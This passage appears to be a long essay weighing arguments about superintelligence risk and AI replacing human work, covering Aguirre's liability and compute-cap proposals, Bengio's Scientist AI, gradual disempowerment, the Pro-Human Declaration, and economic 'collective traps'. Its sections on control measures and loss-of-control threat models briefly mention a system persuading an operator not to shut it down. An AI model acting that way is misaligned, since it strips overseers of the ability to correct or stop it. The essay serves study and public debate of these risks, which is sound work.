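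Engineers usually make technology safe by letting it fail and then repairing it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares says this method won't work for superintelligence because there are no retries, and he calls for an international ban.

The third premise is close to true by definition, since people who had lost control would also have lost the means to take it back. The main dispute is whether they would lose it in stages that they could notice and reverse, or all at once.

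Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect useful warnings of the danger. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, because a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt. They say weaker systems will cause accidents, but argue in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that a warning doesn't help people who don't know how to fix the fault. Their example is OceanGate, whose founder received repeated warnings about his submersible before it imploded in 2023.

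They also complain that AI companies have not reacted meaningfully to earlier warnings. That is less true after 2026, when OpenAI shelved a finished model and Anthropic delayed training its next one, though delaying a model doesn't solve the problem of controlling it. The second premise will be much weaker if the companies resume with a method that keeps agents within their limits and also works on stronger models. But if they resume because a competitor is catching up, the comparison to OceanGate will seem fair.

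### Where Aguirre would draw the line

Aguirre sees the acute danger in AI that combines high levels of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He singles out this combination because it makes people so effective and would let machines replace them altogether. He does not think intelligence is dangerous by itself; AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human Go players and posed no threat. He calls controllable AI without this combination "Tool AI", and would attach the heaviest liability to systems that have it.

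| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Who pays for harm, under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant of modest ability | High | High | Low | The maker, if somebody proves fault |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High at driving | As now, under existing car regulation |
| Expert system that answers questions and cannot act | Low | High | High | The maker, if somebody proves fault |
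| Full artificial general intelligence | High | High | High | Everyone responsible for the product, whether or not they were at fault |

In the last case, executives could also face criminal charges. Developers could avoid the stricter rules by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or safely under control. Aguirre starts with liability rules because legislators could change them faster than they could create a regulator. Later, a regulator would license the most capable systems and demand proof of safety before anyone built them.

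Two caps on computing power would back this up. One would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times his estimate for training GPT-4. The other would limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, at least 10,000 times what he thinks a model needs to handle text at human speed. The few firms that make nearly all the advanced chips could build in locks that shut a chip down unless the regulator renewed the chip's licence. Worldwide caps would also require agreement between rival governments.

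The caps would weaken as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same held for general AI, developers would need only about 1/98 as much computing after five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). They could then build, under the cap, a system that would take nearly 10²⁹ operations today. He admits that in this case a limit on computing would not stay useful for long.

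For systems with some autonomy, he wants the kind of guarantee that engineers give for aircraft, with a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally, developers would prove mathematically that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he thinks that AI software for writing proofs could extend the method to much more complex ones. But a proof would require a precise definition of "people can always stop this system", and nobody has one that covers both copies on other computers and an operator whom the system has persuaded not to shut it down.

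The systems on sale have also moved towards his danger zone since March 2025, when he wrote that most of them could not carry out complex plans accurately. The best now finish tasks that take a person about a week.

### How much specialised tools can do

In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superhuman AI. His best example is AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of growth if companies learned to use them. Aguirre accepts that cures will take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost".

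Other critics doubt that superintelligence would bring the cures. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, makes that case about cancer in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. The philosophy paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) disputes the claim that people should accept more climate damage now because a future superintelligence will repair it. It concludes that we have too little reason to think such a system is close.

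In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it, a more ambitious goal than a set of narrow tools. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would answer questions by weighing the theories together, and would report how uncertain each answer is. Researchers could ask which experiment would teach them most. Operators could ask how likely another AI system's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the system. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* likewise proposes that machines supply the ability and people supply the will.

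A successful Scientist AI could outperform people at nearly all mental tasks and still have no goals of its own. The Statement's definition is based only on ability, so its prohibition would cover such a system until both conditions were met. Aguirre would treat it more leniently because it is passive, as long as it stayed under his caps.

A specialised system can suggest possible drugs, but researchers still have to test them. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 2,335 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The model then ranked about 6,000 known compounds, and the researchers picked one that had previously been studied for diabetes, which they named halicin. It killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. The model also searched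 more than 100 million other molecules, and eight of the 23 suggestions the team tested worked against bacteria.

FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, gave general language models a less well-defined job. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues started with dry macular degeneration, a disease that destroys eyesight. Their system read the literature, proposed strengthening a process in the eye's cells, suggested drugs and experiments, and analysed the results. People did the laboratory work. The system chose ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which had the desired effect on cells in a dish, though nobody had yet shown that it helps patients.

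The specialised model could test far more molecules, but only after people had chosen the question and collected thousands of labelled answers. Nobody has a list of molecules that stop Alzheimer's disease, so a similar model for it would have little to learn from. A general system can help to choose the question. This counts against the idea that systems like AlphaFold are enough, but not against Aguirre's wider category, which allows general systems with people in charge, and Robin was well short of superhuman.

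General systems have since done more impressive work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased general model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In biology, Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen group replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

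The mathematical results suggest that generality is useful in itself, and that researchers confined to narrow tools would miss discoveries. They also support Aguirre's argument, because nobody needs a superhuman system for results that existing systems can achieve. The remaining case for superhuman AI therefore depends on problems that today's systems and their users cannot solve together. There may be many such problems, but developers have not shown which they are, or that more intelligence is what researchers lack.

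Some defenders of general agents also argue that agents able to do every kind of work would speed up medicine more than a better medical tool could, because medicine depends on whole industries. A bigger research budget in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, for example, because they needed large-scale production of liquid helium. The same example shows that discovery is only part of the job, since a superhuman scientist would still have to wait for somebody to build the plant that produces the helium.

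### How tools become agents

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012 as a safer alternative to the systems that MIRI feared. His example was Google Maps, which shows a driver the best route but doesn't drive the car. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that customers would prefer a version that drives. He added that a system that chooses its own experiments and sources will learn better than one that waits for instructions, so agents would be more intelligent as well as more convenient.

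Turning an AI that answers questions well into an agent takes little extra software. A program prompts the AI for the next step towards a goal, carries out that step, gives it the result and repeats the process. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside developer published AutoGPT, which used OpenAI's model this way. It worked badly because the model made too many mistakes over a long series of steps, but better models have since made fewer. A Scientist AI would need protection against being turned into an agent in the same way, since anyone could ask it which action would be most likely to bring about a given result.

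Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote. He writes that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or models that avoid questions about what to do.

The pressure to remove human checks comes partly from the time they take. Suppose the receptionist's dental practice buys an assistant that drafts 90 messages a day to patients and insurers, and she spends a minute approving each one, or an hour and a half in total. If she corrects only three drafts in the first month, her employer will probably tell the assistant to send the messages itself. Changing that setting turns the tool into an agent, which may be reasonable for dental appointments. A laboratory or an army would face the same choice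 with more at stake, and with rivals who had already stopped checking. Aguirre's liability rules would make it expensive for developers to sell highly capable systems that run unchecked, but only in countries that adopted the rules.

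## The case against replacing people

Suppose the AI assistant at the dental practice works perfectly and never exceeds its instructions. Patients get answers sooner, and after a year the practice no longer needs a receptionist. The owner is still in control and can switch the assistant off at any time. Some critics of AI would still object, because they think replacing people does harm even when people control the machines, and that money cannot make up for all of that harm.

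### The coalition against a "race to replace"

A broad American coalition made this objection in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which begins with a choice between two paths. On the first, which the signatories call a "race to replace", companies replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. On the second, people keep control of AI tools that make them more capable. The signatories do not oppose AI as such. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and helped coordinate the project, spoke of AI's "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish" in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

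The Declaration has 33 principles in five parts:

| Part | Some of the principles |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Off-switches for powerful systems; the same conditional ban on superintelligence as in the Statement on Superintelligence |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies; widely shared gains; democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work |
| Protecting the human experience | No AI that supplants family, friendship or faith communities; safety tests for chatbots before release, as for drugs |
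| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; control over one's own data; systems that do not enfeeble their users |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | Legal liability for defects; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

None of these principles would stop the practice from replacing its receptionist. The signatories want people to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and her employer has made that choice. They also want democratic support for AI's role in transforming work, but do not say whether this means a law, a union agreement or something else. They are clearest about relationships, so the Declaration gives more protection against a chatbot replacing a friend than against one replacing a clerk.

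The supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is part of the largest US union federation. Steve Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

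Their reasons differ. In the same press release, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Aguirre talked about lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires. Actors have an obvious reason to fear software that can imitate them, while religious and parents' groups got principles about faith communities and children. Most of these groups represent workers, parents, teachers or pastors. Other people depend on them, and AI could take over part of each role.

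Such varied groups could agree partly because the principles are so general. A progressive may take "shared prosperity" to mean higher taxes on AI companies, and a conservative may take it to mean jobs that can support a family. The Project Liberty Institute signed but said that some provisions on liability and competition still needed more detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the AI safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. The coalition can cite the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), in which large majorities of likely voters backed human oversight of AI, but legislators who agree on the aim would still have to decide which jobs to protect and what to give up to protect them.

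### The Pope and the dignity of work

The Catholic Church has opposed treating workers as mere inputs since the industrial revolution. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Pope Leo XIII defended private property but also held that employers owed workers a living wage and that workers could form associations to protect themselves. Pope Leo XIV said after his election in 2025 that he had chosen his name mainly because of that letter, since AI was bringing another industrial revolution. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". By signing it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, he placed AI within the Church's teaching on labour.

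John Paul II gave the main philosophical argument of that teaching in *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He held that work gets its value first from the person who does it, and only then from what it produces. On this view, even if a machine does a job better, that does not settle whether it should do the job.

The Vatican had already applied this tradition to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis. The note says technology is never quite neutral, because products reflect the outlook of the people who build, own and use them. It expresses concern that a few companies hold too much power over AI, and that replacing workers with it would enrich a few people at the expense of many. *Antiqua et Nova* also distinguishes human intelligence, which depends on a body and on relationships, from a machine's performance of tasks. But it welcomes AI's promise in medicine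 and education, so the Church's complaint was about what AI is for and who directs it.

### What a job gives besides pay

A person can reach a similar conclusion without the Church's beliefs. The receptionist's job gives her a wage, but also skills, colleagues, a reason to leave the house, and patients who would notice if she were gone. A government income scheme would replace only the wage. If the other things matter to her, she could receive her full salary for life and still be worse off. The compensation test would count that loss only if it used the sum she would accept to give up the job, which may be much more than the job pays.

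The best-known evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory closed around 1930 and most families lost their work. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books, and that many of the men spent their days aimlessly. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose, social standing and regular activity. But the villagers were also very poor, so the study cannot show how they would have fared with a good income and no work.

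The philosopher John Danaher takes nearly the opposite view in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that work is bad for most people, partly because employers dominate their staff and jobs take over the rest of life. He thinks society should hasten the automation of work so that people can spend their time on games and other pursuits they value for their own sake. But employers automate the tasks that machines can do cheaply, which are not always the tasks that people hate. An actor may lose her work years before a hotel cleaner does. Some of the faults Danaher finds also come from how employers run workplaces, and shorter hours or stronger unions could reduce them without removing the work.

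Retired people are better evidence than Marienthal that life without a job can go well. Many have an adequate income and fill their days with grandchildren, gardens and volunteering, so paid work is not the only source of purpose. But most retired people worked for decades, which gave them a pension and a sense of having done their part, and they live in a society where other people still work. Nobody has seen how a generation would fare if it grew up expecting that no one would ever need its labour.

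Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme future in *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which technology can do almost everything better than people. Jobs would disappear, and so would the practical reason for many things people do in their free time. A machine might even be better at bringing up their children. He suggests people could still have pleasure, absorbing activities, and purposes they set for themselves or one another, as players do in a game. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines a less extreme future with a shorter working week, universities that teach for the sake of learning, and more people in jobs that depend on human contact.

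Bostrom largely assumes that people have already solved the practical and political problems, and asks what would be worth doing afterwards. His answer may be enough for someone who fears boredom, but it does not explain why whoever controls the machines would keep providing for everyone else. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks a future controlled by AI or a small unelected group would be bad "even if we are materially well off".

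### Why governments serve people they need

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, trace much of ordinary people's political weight to the fact that states cannot run without them. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army.
2. People can withhold their cooperation, so governments have had to offer them something in return, such as schools and political rights.
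3. AI could generate most of the tax revenue and do much of the work of officials and soldiers.
4. Governments would then lose less by ignoring the public.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion from people's wages and spending and $20 billion from company profits. A long strike that halves what people pay would cost it $40 billion. If AI did most of the work, so that people paid only $10 billion and companies paid $90 billion, the same strike would cost it $5 billion. Every citizen would still have one vote, but the government would have much less to fear from refusing their demands between elections or from making elections less fair.

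Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states" as a present-day parallel. These states live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens take less part in politics. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its enormous oil revenue, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of money. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so it does not show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people at all.

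Pensioners have political influence even though no employer needs them, because they vote in large numbers. Working relatives and younger voters who expect to grow old also help protect their interests, but that protection would be weaker if hardly anyone worked.

The argument is most worrying when applied to the use of force. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers who could refuse an order or join a coup. Barak fears AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. Obedient AI is therefore dangerous here, even though people who worry about losing control of AI want it to be obedient.

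### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond the state. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over the institutions that shape their lives as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by the machines. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but institutions also stay aligned because they depend on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

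Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most of the money now paid to workers will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale. Competition would push even reluctant managers to replace people with AI, as in Aguirre's example of a chief executive with an AI adviser.

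Culture has also depended on people to keep ideas alive. An idea that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves could keep such an idea going however much it harmed people.

People might at first grow richer as they lose influence. If their combined income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall from nearly all to about 3%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are producing more art than ever but have little influence over the states around them. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Buyers with the other 97% of the money would also want land and energy,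 and could bid up the price of both.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. The government would have more leverage over citizens because they would depend on it for their living and it would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing the government and public opinion.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out conflict and resistance. He argues that a sociologically realistic forecast would include feedback that slows the process as well as feedback that speeds it up. People react to what they expect AI to do, and they may organise, protest or refuse to use it long before they lose their influence. The Pro-Human coalition is an example. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people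 can decide not to go through.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies and states would have reasons to work against them. They do not show that resistance would fail, so their claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible is weaker than their account of the incentives. Jedlička thinks the conflict could itself cause severe disruption, and he does not show that resistance would succeed.

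Barak thinks voters would not put up with a "permanent underclass" as long as democracy lasts, because few politicians in either US party strictly believe in free markets and voters on both sides dislike AI. This is a good reply to the idea that mass poverty would follow automatically, but Barak admits that AI could weaken the checks that protect democracy.

Early prosperity would not settle the dispute. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time and then collapse before machines can do every task. They propose tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share, and how many major company decisions AI systems make. If labour's share fell a long way and governments still did what voters wanted, that would be evidence against their theory.

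### Few hands or many

Attempts to prevent one kind of bad outcome can make another more likely. Barak describes one such conflict, between control and distribution. People who mainly fear misuse or loss of control want to restrict the most powerful models to governments and trusted companies, while those who mainly fear concentrated power want to spread access widely and make companies and governments reveal how they use AI.

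Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of letting it cause serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 3% with three such organisations and about 95% with 300. A safety regulator would therefore prefer three. But those three would have abilities that nobody else could match, and a government that wanted to misuse those abilities would need to win over only three sets of managers.

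These figures don't include the benefits of wider access. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because even a small hospital could afford an AI that watches its network day and night. He is less sure about biological weapons. He would keep restrictions narrow and tie them to measurable risks. He also wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI so that they can monitor a government that uses it. His employer profits from selling AI widely, but the concern about secrecy does not depend on that.

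One of his scenarios shows how a safety measure could backfire. Terrorists use AI in an attack, and a frightened US government restricts all new models to national security work and AI labs' own research. The public can no longer see what the new models can do. China responds with a secret programme, and each side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive lead.

A pause in development has a similar problem. Inspectors would need intrusive powers to enforce it, and it could protect the leading companies from competitors, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of states that already had nuclear weapons. Barak still does not reject a pause, and he was pleasantly surprised by a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that combined one with open research and wide access to AI.

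Neither control nor distribution would give the receptionist back her job. A ban on superhuman AI would not cover an assistant that books appointments and argues with insurers. If everyone had access to the best AI, the dental practice would have it too and still would not need her. Wide access could keep a few owners from having power over her. But to keep the bargaining power that comes from being needed, people would have to reserve some work for themselves and accept that some services would be slower or more expensive.

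## Why a useful technology can make life harder

Reserving some work for people would not protect them from every downside of more capable AI. The receptionist could keep her job, own a good AI assistant and still find her days more tiring than before. Critics of technology made this complaint about cars, washing machines and email long before chatbots. An invention that people adopt for sensible reasons can work as advertised, take nobody's job and still make life less comfortable.

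The American critic Neil Postman thought people should ask of any new technology what problem it solves, whose problem that is, and what new problems it would create. In *Building a Bridge to the Eighteenth Century* (1999), he recalled asking a car salesman what problem cruise control solved. The salesman said it was the problem of keeping your foot on the accelerator, which had never troubled Postman in decades of driving. A chatbot that explains a hospital letter solves a real problem for the patient and creates few new ones, while one that writes job applications helps the applicant but creates a problem for whoever has to read them.

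The promised comfort can disappear in several ways. People may raise their standards until the work takes as long as it used to. An optional product may become compulsory because shops and employers start to assume everyone has it. Businesses may pass work from their staff to their customers. Rivals may all adopt the product, so nobody gets ahead. People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without it.

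### A car that goes five miles an hour

The social critic Ivan Illich made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Energy and Equity* (1973). He added the hours a typical American man spent driving and parking his car to the hours the man worked to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. The total was more than 1,600 hours a year, in which the man travelled 7,500 miles. That is about 4.7 miles an hour, not much faster than walking.

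Illich lists what goes into the 1,600 hours but not how long each item takes, and the total looks too high. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the driving takes 300 hours. If parking takes another 100, the man must spend 1,200 hours earning the money for the car, or 60% of a 2,000-hour working year. If he needs only 500 hours to pay for it, the total is 900 hours and his speed is about 8 miles an hour, which is faster than Illich's figure but no faster than a cyclist could go.

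The car still saves time over a fixed distance. Illich says people walk at three to four miles an hour, so walking 7,500 miles would take at least 1,875 hours. But he argues that people without cars would not need to travel so far. Once most people drive, shops and workplaces move further apart, and doctors stop visiting patients at home because patients can get to a hospital. People without cars then lose the home visits and the nearby shops and jobs that people used to have.

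Illich calls this a "radical monopoly". Cars have one when people cannot live normally without a car of any make, whereas Ford would have an ordinary monopoly if drivers could buy only Fords. He also argues that beyond a certain speed "no one can save time without forcing another to lose it". In Bombay, for example, a few car owners made quick trips while their cars held up thousands of bicycles and pedicabs.

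He thought motors improved life up to a threshold, which he put at about 15 miles an hour for traffic, though he gave little evidence for that number. His argument bears on the next-step question because a more capable AI could cross such a threshold even if today's systems have not. For example, if most patients had AI agents to make their appointments, a dental practice might stop answering the phone, and a patient who preferred to call would have to get an agent too.

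### Fifty hours of housework

Researchers have better data on housework. In *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) argued that household appliances mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, while standards of cleanliness kept rising. The average American housewife, for example, spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* Families with a washing machine stopped paying laundresses and commercial laundries, and they changed their sheets and underwear more often. By the 1980s a housewife was washing roughly ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

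The car moved work from businesses to their customers. Grocers, bakers and butchers used to deliver, but stopped as more housewives learned to drive. By 1974 women were spending about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Replacing a help desk with a chatbot could have the same effect if customers have to solve problems that an employee would have solved for them.

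The sociologist Joann Vanek found the same pattern in housework as a whole. Her *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) reported that women without paid jobs spent as much time on it as their counterparts had about 50 years earlier. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) returned to the early studies, in which thousands of women had kept diaries, and found an average of 51.9 hours a week. Women with electricity and plumbing did about as many hours as women without. In a 1943 Mississippi study, black and white housewives both spent about 53 hours a week on housework, although only 2 of the 39 poorest black households had a kitchen sink.

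The sink was still useful. Poor families had smaller homes, plainer meals and dirtier clothes, so the same hours of work produced less. In theory, cheaper machines may or may not reduce housework, as Ramey shows with a simple model. If machines can easily replace a person's time, cheaper machines lead households to do more paid work and less housework. If machines and time mostly work together, cheaper machines make each hour at home more productive, and the household may choose a cleaner house over fewer hours of housework.

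Women's hours did fall eventually. Ramey estimates that women aged 18 to 64 did about 6 hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men did 13 hours more over the whole period, so much of the work moved from women to men. Counting children and older people as well, Americans did slightly more housework per person in 2005 than in 1900. *Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016) rejects even Vanek's original claim, after a study of many of the diaries, which survived in the US National Archives. The disagreement is mostly about the years before 1965, when most homes got their electricity, running water and appliances. It is fairly clear that women's housework fell sharply afterwards.

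### Quicker tasks, and more of them

In *Social Acceleration* (2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that people feel short of time despite having so many time-saving machines because the number of things they do has grown faster than the speed at which they do them. Suppose an office worker writes 10 letters a day at 12 minutes each, which takes two hours. Email cuts the time to 6 minutes each, but she now writes 40 messages a day, which takes four hours. A tool that makes a task s times faster saves time only if people do the task fewer than s times as often.

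Sometimes people want more of the result, so the extra work is not a loss. *Time for the family* (Gershuny, 1997) reports that parents had doubled the time they spent looking after children since 1961, and that mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on it than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Many of them presumably wanted that time with their children. The office worker, by contrast, did not ask for 40 messages. She has to answer them because other people can write to her so easily, and they have to answer hers.

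Rosa also thinks that modern economies must keep speeding up just to stay as they are, because a firm that stands still loses customers to its competitors. This would explain why employees rarely keep the time they save. If an AI assistant lets the receptionist finish her letters by noon, her employer will probably find her something else to do in the afternoon.

The loss of skills is harder to notice, since it causes no trouble while the machine works. Illich described the "habitual passenger", who can no longer imagine getting anywhere under his own power. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a further difficulty. Engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the rest to an operator, who must handle the hardest cases with the least practice. A receptionist who has not argued with an insurer for two years will be poor at it when the AI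 assistant gets stuck. However, few people regret being unable to shoe a horse. Losing a skill matters if people will need it again, enjoyed using it, or need it to check the machine's work.

### A hundred applicants for ten jobs

People who compete for a fixed number of prizes can lose all the time a technology saves them. Suppose 100 people want work and 100 firms advertise jobs, but only 10 firms will hire anyone. At first, each applicant writes to 10 firms and spends 30 minutes on each application. With AI, an application takes 3 minutes, so everyone writes to all 100 firms and still spends five hours applying.

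| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per person | 10 | 100 |
| Time for each application | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total time per person | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Applications the firms receive | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Firms' reading time, at 2 minutes each | 33 hours | 333 hours |
| People hired | 10 | 10 |

The applicants gain nothing, and the firms have 300 more hours of reading unless they use AI to do it. If everyone had kept to 10 applications, each person would have finished in half an hour, but no applicant can hold the others to that limit. The first person to use AI sends 100 of 1,090 applications, or about 9%, while the last person to hold out sends 10 of 9,910, or about 0.1%. If firms chose at random, adopting AI early would improve an applicant's chances, and the last person to refuse it would have a much lower chance than everyone else.

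*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies a real market of this sort, Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers send a price and a written proposal. It compares about 33,000 coding jobs posted before the release of ChatGPT with about 28,000 posted after it. The average job attracted 29 applications before and 63 after, while the share of jobs that led to a hire was 97% of its old level. The average time spent on an application fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1. Multiplying the averages suggests that applicants together spent about 43 minutes on each job before and 68 minutes after.

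AI cannot explain all of this. Unlike in the example above, most of the extra competition came from a more crowded market. 46% more workers were applying for 17% fewer jobs, while the average worker sent only 23% more applications. The records also cover only the website's own writing tool, which produced 14% of the later applications, so we can't tell from them how many workers used ChatGPT elsewhere.

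Galdin and Silbert focus more on what employers could learn from a proposal. Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal showed that the worker had read the advert and made an effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. A clearly better-tailored proposal raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting his price by $26, for jobs that mostly paid between $30 and $250. After ChatGPT, employers cared much less about tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

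To isolate this effect, they simulated the earlier market with proposals that gave employers no information. Because good workers could no longer use proposals to show their ability, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total value of the market to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals.

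### Products that users would pay to get rid of

The job market has the structure of a collective trap, a case in which each person gains by adopting a product but all would be better off if nobody had it. A trap is hard to prove, because people in one behave exactly like satisfied customers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a way to tell them apart. They offered American college students real money to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, on different conditions:

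| Average value to active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted to leave when other participating students at their university were leaving | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participating students, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

Economists normally treat the first amount as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. By that measure, TikTok gives the average user $55 of benefit a month. But the same user would pay $24 for the whole group to lose it. Together, the two amounts imply that being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is $79 worse for a student than having no TikTok on campus. Using TikTok reduces that loss to $24, so students use it. About 60% of TikTok's users and 46% of Instagram's would have paid for everyone to leave.

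The students may have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps. Users still valued these when asked about everyone losing them, so the method does not make every product look like a trap. But only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the main experiment, and those who refused may have liked the apps more. The students also knew that the group might never actually leave the apps. Those who thought it more likely to happen were more in favor of it, which suggests that the average understates how much the students wanted to be rid of the apps.

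In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. They point out that a company in such a market can win customers by making life worse for people who do not use its product, without improving the product. They would therefore regulate features that mainly penalise non-users.

Neither experiment covered chatbots. A chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement is probably more like a map, since a tenant doesn't benefit when her neighbours lack one. The researchers' other surveys are more relevant to more capable AI. In response to a hypothetical question, many consumers said they would like companies to release new versions of some products less often. Those who buy each new version to keep up with others might be happier if everyone upgraded more slowly.

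### How knowledge can leave everyone worse off

A discovery can create a trap of this kind even if everyone is rational and well informed. Basu and Weibull (2024), in *A knowledge curse*, begin with two people who each have a good option, which can be called A. If both choose it, both get 53 points. Then somebody discovers a new option, C. The table gives your points:

| | The other person chooses A | The other person chooses C |
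|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 53 | 0 |
| You choose C | 55 | 1 |

You do better with C whatever the other person does. The same is true for them, so you both choose C and get 1 point each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result both would rather avoid. Mass-producing job applications is a milder version of C.

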